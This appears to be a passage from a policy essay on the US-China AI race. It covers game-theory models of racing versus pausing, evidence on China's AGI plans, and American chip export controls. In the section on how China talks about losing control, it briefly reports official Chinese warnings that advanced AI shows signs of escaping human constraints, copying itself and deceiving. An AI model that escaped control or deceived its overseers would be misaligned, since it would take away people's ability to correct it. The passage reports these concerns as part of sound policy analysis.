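where r is the rival's safety level. The first part covers the case in which the country wins. It gains 1 if it keeps control and loses C if it does not. In the second part the rival wins. The country is left with 1 − W if the rival keeps control, and again loses C if the rival does not, because loss of control harms everyone.

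If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is about 2.718. Racing while the other country pauses has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. If σ is 0.1 and the two countries are equally capable, this raises the racing country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

Now let W be 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. The drop from winning to losing safely is then 1, and the drop from losing safely to catastrophe is C. If C is 4, the second drop is four times as large as the first. Roussel and colleagues draw their results as maps and do not print payoffs, so the payoffs in the next table are calculated from their formula for two equal countries.

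| A country's choice | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and the rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races, and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Races, and the rival races | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Pauses, and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields more than pausing whether the rival pauses (0.57 versus 0.50) or races (0.28 versus 0.06). When C is 4, it is a trust game. Racing yields 0.30 less than pausing if the rival pauses, but still 0.13 more if the rival races.

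### The four thresholds

For each country there is a value of C above which it pauses if the rival pauses, and another above which it pauses even if the rival races. Let B stand for (1 − s)/σ, the strength of the boost from racing, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A country pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and pauses against a racing rival if

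C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Each of the two formulas gives one threshold per country, so there are four thresholds. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5. If the countries are equal, q is 0.5, and the first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. The table repeats this calculation for other settings.

| Setting | Country | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
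|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Leader | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |
| Equal countries, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Equal countries, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, both may pause or both may race. In Safe Harmony, both pause without having to trust each other. Two equal countries are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. In Subversion, which arises only when one country is ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

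In the Trust world, how sure a country must be that its rival will pause varies widely. If C is 2, a country equal to its rival should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the rival will too. If C is 4, 31 percent is enough. A country that fears catastrophe more can therefore pause with less confidence in the other government.

### What a lead and a smaller prize change

With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both countries pause. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. Because a laggard that is likely to lose has more to gain from a gamble, it joins a pause only when C exceeds 3.6, while an equal would consider one at 1.6. The leader becomes cautious at a lower C. Above a gap of about 0.13, the Trust world disappears because the leader no longer needs any assurance when C is high enough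 to persuade the laggard.

These numbers can support both strategies. Let C be 2. Two equal countries that don't trust each other both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If they do trust each other, the chance is zero. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the chance is about 6 percent. A lead therefore cuts the danger by more than half without any agreement, but it also rules out the outcome with no danger.

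With a larger lead of 0.5, a racing laggard would win only about 3 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would fall below half a percent. This is the model's best case for the dominance strategy, and it matches Aschenbrenner's claim that a country far ahead has room to be careful. But the model starts with this gap already in place. It leaves out the race to open the gap, the theft of model weights and attacks on data centres, and the objections to Aschenbrenner's plan are mostly about these.

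*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives another reason for caution about leads. If hostility is moderate or the trailing country is weak, that country waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. If hostility is strong, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way too. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and players who fell behind took more risks. But the risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment does not show how people treat a danger to everyone.

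Making victory less valuable has a simpler effect than a lead. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, W falls to 0.7 and the two thresholds for equal countries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. With C at 1, this turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. A credible promise to share medicines, technology and economic gains would lower W, as would a guarantee that the winner would leave the loser's government alone. The loser has to believe the promise before the race is over, without having seen how the winner will use its power.

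*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing and would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Eliminating the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. This share depends on Gan's starting assumption of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, the share is 69 percent, and it is smaller still if each company is first made to bear the full risk it creates. States also compete for security and status, which are harder to share than revenue.

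### A pause in which somebody still wins

Roussel and colleagues' formula models careful development with perfect safety, although they present their result as a case for a moratorium. When two equal countries pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner is certain to control it, whereas under a real moratorium nobody would build it.

The difference changes the thresholds. If a real halt is worth 0.5 to each country, the same as mutual pausing in the model, and a country that breaks the halt is certain to win, then cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The halt is therefore stable only if C is above 2.3, compared with 1.6 for careful development. The threshold would be lower for a country that values the present world more than an even chance of victory, and higher for one that expects to decline without superintelligence.

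The upper threshold disappears. A country that truly stops while its rival races has no chance of winning and does nothing to make the rival safer, so it would do better to race, however large C is. Safe Harmony, the most hopeful world on the map, therefore depends on letting both countries continue.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion about unilateral restraint by another route. In their model for RAND, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets the smaller amount B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

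(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust game if c is larger. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 1.8.

In this model it is never rational to hold back against a country that accelerates, because the rival's choice has already imposed the cost c on everyone and restraint only reduces the chance of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, the chance of catastrophe depends only on how careless the winner is. A country that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If C is above 8.9, that small reduction makes pausing rational even though the country will probably lose.

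Which assumption fits AI better depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the first superintelligence, a careful competitor that might build it first makes the world safer. If every hurried project is dangerous, including the one that comes second, Abraham and colleagues' assumption fits better. The second view seems more realistic while several companies in each country are training powerful models. On that view, restraint by one country works only as part of an agreement or as a signal that leads to one.

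### How much danger, and who knows what

The 15 percent chance of catastrophe is an input to the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These opinions are the best evidence available, but they don't measure the actual risk.

Changing the risk figure also changes how much faster a racing country goes, because the model uses the same number for both. If racing carries a 5 percent risk, the thresholds for equal countries are about 2.9 and 5.2. With a 30 percent risk, they are 0.6 and 21. Greater danger makes it easier to agree on a mutual pause, as one would expect, but it also makes a country less willing to pause alone, because in the model a rival that takes more risk moves faster. Real precautions vary a great deal in how much they slow development.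 Stopping a training run, for example, slows it much more than guarding model weights against theft does.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the effect of luck more fully. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory nearly certain. They measure decisiveness as 1 divided by σ, so σ settings of 0.1 and 0.2 give values of 10 and 5. They find that less decisive races are generally safer, as the thresholds above also suggest, because cutting corners is less tempting when it might not bring victory. Believing that superintelligence is close and that the leading laboratory will certainly reach it first could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is wrong.

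Emery-Xu and colleagues also correct the earlier finding that information is harmful. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less hard, while those who are close cut safety to win. In the simulations, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6, and is safer below that.

The paper illustrates the point with two Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Open information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public, and it set off a space race because it showed that the two countries were close. The cases were chosen to fit the theory,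 so they are more useful for explaining it than for testing it. The Sputnik case is the more worrying comparison for the United States and China because their AI models are months apart.

The two models treat catastrophe differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues follow Armstrong in making defeat at worst as bad as a disaster, which amounts to setting C at zero. Countries in their model can choose any level of safety, and close rivals in a very decisive race choose almost none. In the other model, countries have only two choices, and equal countries can both be careful if C is large. The more hopeful result comes mainly from assuming that a catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

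### When the race takes time

Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, because a single choice cannot represent a race in which governments watch each other for years. A country can punish its rival for accelerating by accelerating itself in later rounds. The threat of punishment works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, since a country that expects to win this year has little reason to fear punishment next year.

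The income that countries earn before AGI arrives also matters. In the example above, the temptation to accelerate is 1.8. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and each country sticks to one policy throughout. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, restraint holds when it earns at least 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn at least 0.8 more. In practice, faster development often brings in more customers and investment, so this income may favour racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that shared risks that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

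*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the racing speed. Slowing to match that knowledge would mean giving up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth, which is worthwhile for both companies if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 percent a year.

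Even then, companies may race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when risk is low and only pacing can last when it is high, but either can last at intermediate levels. Pacing becomes harder when companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Pacing would be even harder there, because governments can hide more than companies can.

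Their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, shows why trust and openness do not always work together. If each company suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, both race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. Faster detection can then make matters worse, because each company would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

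A country that is six months ahead can sometimes pause for longer than six months before its rival catches up. In an illustrative example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the pause can last 12 months, because the follower draws 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. China's shortage of chips would therefore lengthen an American pause, provided that China depends on copying to this extent.

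An agreement also gets harder to keep over time. Chips continue to improve and accumulate during a pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both countries do matching safety research and 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs and are not forecasts. Equality makes the laggard more willing to pause in the one-shot model, but in Gan's model it leaves less time to respond when somebody cheats, which somewhat weakens the case for negotiating between equals.

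### When the two governments fear different things

Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same C. They argue that governments' estimates of it are rising, citing polls, open letters from researchers, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Public concern has been more durable than government policy, but the model depends on the government's estimate.

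Suppose two equal countries disagree about C, which one puts at 4 and the other at 1. The less worried country races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would join a mutual pause, but it would pause while its rival raced only if it put C above 8.9, so it races too. The result is the same as if both governments doubted the danger. Fear of losing control can therefore support an agreement between the United States and China only if leaders in both countries are worried enough.

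## Is China racing, and would American restraint change that?

Supporters of the dominance strategy usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence and would continue if the United States stopped. Supporters of the negotiation strategy assume that China has other priorities, or that it would hold back if the United States did. There is plenty of evidence about China's aims, because the government publishes its plans and company founders talk openly about theirs, but far less about how China would react to American restraint, because nobody has tried it.

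### What the government plans

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan. Its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*. The plan does not mention AGI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compares the plan to "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme for spreading internet use through industry and public services.

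The 2017 plan, which Americans often cite as the start of the race, mentions AGI once, in a line about mathematical models and theories. That line is ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the term in 2023, the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained that it meant AI that can handle many kinds of task rather than just one. But the same article called this "strong AI" and said it generalises the way a person does, which is close to what American companies mean by AGI. The ambiguity is therefore weaker evidence against a race to AGI than sceptics suggest.

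The five-year plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence that China is interested in AGI. It calls for exploring paths to AGI and treats "general-purpose large models" separately in the next sentence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, concludes that the plan's term for AGI can no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI". Qian still describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced of it. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and "explore" is a weak commitment compared with the numerical targets for AI adoption.

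Beijing could be hiding a larger effort, so Chan suggests checking what it does with chips, data centres and models. If Beijing were racing, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, but in early 2026 it was limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. It would also take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and pool their chips, and Chan found no sign of that. It would keep the best Chinese models secret, whereas it encourages Chinese companies to publish theirs.

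These signs would appear in a crash programme but might not appear in a slower race. A government that expected the race to last ten years might sensibly build up its own chip industry first. American companies are trying to build superintelligence, yet the United States is not racing either by two of Chan's tests, because Washington has not pooled its companies' chips and the 2025 Action Plan encouraged open-weight models.

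### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, made the best-known case against the race story in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He disputes that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, though he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He considers the story dangerous because people who believe it may start such a race.

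*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of his co-authors on a later paper, traces where the story came from. In 2017 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models argued that it would let China take the lead.

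Transformer also has a possible conflict of interest, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The history still shows that some Americans were certain China had an AGI programme years before there was much evidence of one. It doesn't show that they are wrong now, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Some people in China also describe AI as a race. Zhou Li's September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading society describes an escalating "model race" and says that the American lead keeps shrinking. According to Lin and Chen's *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the state newspaper Global Times in July that China was not seeking competition with any nation. Two months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground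 of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

### What the companies want

Chinese founders sound much more like their American counterparts than Chinese planners do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot for its "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, put it most plainly in September 2025, when he called AGI a certainty and only a starting point for developing a superintelligence able to improve itself.

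Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. That is about $18 billion a year, and Alibaba also needs data centres for its ordinary cloud customers. American companies together were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Alibaba's commitment is too large to be mere publicity, but it is not enough on its own to overtake the American companies.

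Wu also expects a different route to AGI from the one that worries most people in Washington. American companies expect AI to speed up its own progress mainly by writing code and doing research. Wu argues that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely from existing data, which contain only what people have already expressed, and that it must learn by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists agree that AGI will need robots. Robots learn more slowly than software, so this route would probably give other countries more warning. Qian points out that it also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, so Chinese scientists may change their minds if those circumstances change.

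Chinese companies are automating software work much as American ones are. In February 2026 the startup MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a five-stage road map to recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first stage, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses its own improvements and looks for the information it needs, and in the last stage it refines the methods of improvement themselves. The researchers gave no dates and called for strict testing before any update goes into use.

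Chinese AI companies also plan to spend and hire more. The same month, Z.ai said it would spend about 60 percent of a $5 billion fundraising round, or $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Earlier in 2026, Transformer had cited the company's total funds, then about $2 billion, to show how little Chinese companies invested in AGI. The new round more than doubled that total. DeepSeek, which had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, wants to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*.

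Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Global Times, in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, called it the largest open model in the world. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all released the weights of their best models in the summer of 2026. These releases show that Chinese companies want to be near the frontier. They are also evidence against a bid for decisive strategic advantage, because a company cannot keep a secret lead in a model that anyone can download. But a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to publish its weights, and may stop once it is ahead.

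Some founders are also less certain about superintelligence than about AGI. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, said in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects (Business Day, 2025). In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs tentatively concluded from recent Chinese statements that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

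CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* takes the firmest opposing position, that China and the United States are racing to build AGI. It attributes this goal to Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. The evidence is strong for the companies and institutes, but the government's published plans show only an interest in AGI, alongside a much larger programme to put AI to use. The government's support for chips would make sense whether its priority is AGI or applications, because using AI in hospitals and factories also requires chips.

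A superintelligence built by Z.ai or Alibaba would be just as dangerous whether or not Beijing had ordered it. But a government that has not committed itself to superintelligence has less to give up in a negotiation, and Beijing can stop its companies when it wants to. In November 2020, two days before Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group was due to start trading, regulators halted its stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history.

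### How China talks about losing control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published a long article on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Its author warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

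The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the author proposes no slowdown. A shorter version published on the journal's website eleven days later repeated the policy proposals, including the demand that AI always stay under human control, but left out the sentence about human survival. The article is good evidence that the party permits discussion of the danger at a high level, but weaker evidence that the danger shapes policy.

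Chinese regulators had already raised similar concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote in the 2025 edition of its safety framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition added that AI was becoming more capable of deception, according to Mint. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. In the same speech he opposed countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, a veiled reference to American chip controls.

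In China, "human control" of AI means in practice control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Chen Yixin's September article, one of the most detailed official accounts of AI risk, dwelt on rumours, foreign spying and threats to "ideological security", as NDTV Profit reports in *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. An American negotiator could easily be wrong to take talk of "human control" as agreement about safety. But a party that wants to control everything has its own reason to fear an AI that nobody can control, and that shared fear is enough common ground for an agreement.

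Chinese engineers seem less worried than the regulators. Some told Mint that a threat to humanity looked distant because their own models still trailed American ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics research centre, says in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese companies see American ones as dealing with the hard problems of safety, and expect to build on that work. If so, concern in China may rise as its models improve, some months after it rises in the United States. Under the game models, two governments that have the same fears at different times could still miss their chance to agree to stop.

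China's AI diplomacy has focused on access to the technology. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Global Times' *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reports. None of these proposals would cap the capability of the most advanced models.

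The *Qiushi* article recommends building trust by starting with easy subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. It blames export controls for the distrust that blocks work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Starting with easy subjects makes sense if the two governments have decades, but if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, it would leave the most urgent subject until last.

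### Does American racing set an example?

Grace Werner gave the fullest version of this argument in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024). American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, perhaps for good. Chinese leaders can hear this too, and if they believe it, they have to catch up, steal the leading models or stop the leader, for instance by disrupting advanced chip production or moving against Taiwan. Each step would convince more Americans that they were right to race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned of the same danger in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018).

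American conduct could also influence China in ways that don't depend on fear. Chinese companies can learn from a successful American model what is possible and what customers will pay for. Talk of a race may also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's account of the effect.

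Stronger evidence would be Chinese decisions that came soon after American ones, departed from what China was already doing, and were officially attributed to American actions. The strongest evidence would be a case in which the United States eased off and China did the same.

Trade offers some evidence that China responds to American restrictions. The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, and the next summer China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Few people doubt that this was retaliation. The effect on state funding for chips is less clear. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. The same growth would have brought the third to about 300 billion, so the 2022 controls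 might explain the other 44 billion, or about $6 billion. The true effect could be larger, because the 2019 round also followed American sanctions, on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. But the fund began eight years before the controls, and China would have wanted its own chip industry without them.

Relaxing American restrictions has also had one partial test. Around the start of 2026, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip than it had previously permitted. Beijing kept pushing for Chinese chips and was cautious about letting companies buy the American ones. It may have wanted self-sufficiency all along. Or it may have learned from the earlier restrictions that American supplies could stop at any time, in which case lifting restrictions does not fully reverse their effect.

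The timing of China's statements on AGI does not fit a simple story of American provocation. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and in July 2025 the White House declared a race for dominance. China published AI Plus a month later and did not mention AGI in it. Premier Li Qiang had already introduced the AI Plus idea in March 2024, so it was not a response to either American document. The five-year plan did mention AGI later, but Qian traces the surrounding language to Chinese scientists, one of whom, Zheng Nanning, had briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo on AI in April 2025.

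Werner's argument requires Chinese leaders to believe that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, and there is little sign that they do. Chan finds that Chinese experts generally expect to catch up even if the United States gets there first, as their country did with electric cars. This makes the American lead less frightening to them, and it may be why China has not visibly started a crash programme despite years of American talk about winning. But the belief could spread. A leadership that takes an intelligence explosion seriously, as the *Qiushi* article does, might conclude either that AI is too dangerous to rush or that China must not come second.

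There is much stronger evidence that China learns from American technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. China adopted its national AI plan the following year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI as Anthropic announced progress towards it. Chinese interest predated that announcement, since Wu had spoken of self-improving superintelligence nine months earlier, but it did not predate American work on the subject. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once somebody has shown that it works.

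American restraint might therefore slow China down without changing what it wants, though this effect would fade as Chinese companies learned to find new methods themselves. The result depends largely on what the Americans stop doing. If they kept building stronger models without releasing them, Chinese companies would have less to copy, but Beijing would have more reason to suspect a secret race.

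### Would China carry on regardless?

Supporters of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that they often assume this without arguing for it. There is a good case for the claim, though, because China has motives for pursuing AI that would remain if Washington changed its policy. In 2017, before American politicians talked much about a race, China set out to lead the world in AI. It has an ageing population and slowing growth, and it hopes AI will help with both. The party wants better tools for surveillance and censorship, and the army wants AI for its own purposes. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with one another for customers.

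Mint concluded that the people building and regulating China's leading AI models would not slow down while the United States refined its own. Because China is behind, an American pause would give them an easy chance to catch up, and they might see the pause as a trick or a sign of weakness.

But most of these motives are reasons to use AI, and a country can use AI in factories, hospitals and police stations without building superintelligence. Even a perfect agreement to limit the most advanced models would leave China free to pursue nearly everything in the AI Plus plan. Company ambition, military fear and national prestige do lead towards superintelligence. Beijing can overrule the companies, and the military and prestige motives depend partly on what the United States does.

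China's record with nuclear weapons offers some support to both sides. It tested its first bomb in 1964, then kept only a few hundred warheads for decades while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. It evidently saw no need to match them. After 1986 Washington and Moscow cut their combined stockpiles by more than four-fifths, but China did not reduce its own. Since about 2020 it has expanded its arsenal rapidly, to more than 600 warheads by American estimates. Some analysts blame American missile defences, which could make a small arsenal useless, while others think China wants an arsenal that matches its status as a rising power. Analysts also disagree about whether China is pursuing AI in response to the United States or for the sake of status.

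The nuclear comparison also shows why an unconditional American pause would be a poor test of Chinese intentions. China had no obligation to respond to the American and Soviet cuts, and little reason to, because its arsenal was much smaller. A pause that lasted only while China accepted matching limits would give Beijing a reason to comply, and would let outsiders judge its intentions by actions rather than speeches. If the Chinese government believed that AI might threaten human survival, it could order Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai to stop at an agreed level, and outsiders could check whether their next models exceeded it.

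## Chip export controls: the attempt to hold a lead

Since October 2022, the United States has pursued one part of the dominance strategy by limiting the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. Its best models have stayed ahead of China's throughout that time. It is less clear how much of that lead comes from the controls, or whether tighter ones could extend it to the year or two that a long pause for safety would need.

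### Why chips

A frontier developer needs researchers, data, electricity and chips, and China is short mainly of chips. Chips are also the easiest of these to withhold, because only a few companies in the United States and friendly countries supply them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of this memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. One of Nvidia's most advanced server systems weighs nearly two tons, which makes it harder to smuggle than a stolen algorithm that can be emailed.

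The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Huawei used Chinese memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

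### From October 2022 to December 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above a set performance level and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, which stayed legal until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later.

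Policy then changed direction several times. Days before Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to most of the world and added a control on the weights of some closed models. In April, the Trump administration made Nvidia seek licences for the H20, a weaker chip built for the Chinese market. It announced in May that it would not enforce the Biden rule, and in July it promised to grant the H20 licences. Beijing soon barred Chinese firms from buying the chip, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

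On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers must show that American customers will still have enough chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. The US government takes 25 percent of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

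By the end of May 2026 Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Fewer may have arrived, because Beijing was still discouraging purchases.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not legally buy. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to take it home. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules banned exports of advanced chips "for" a Chinese company, but did not clearly state whether the ban applied when a foreign data centre sold computing time to one.

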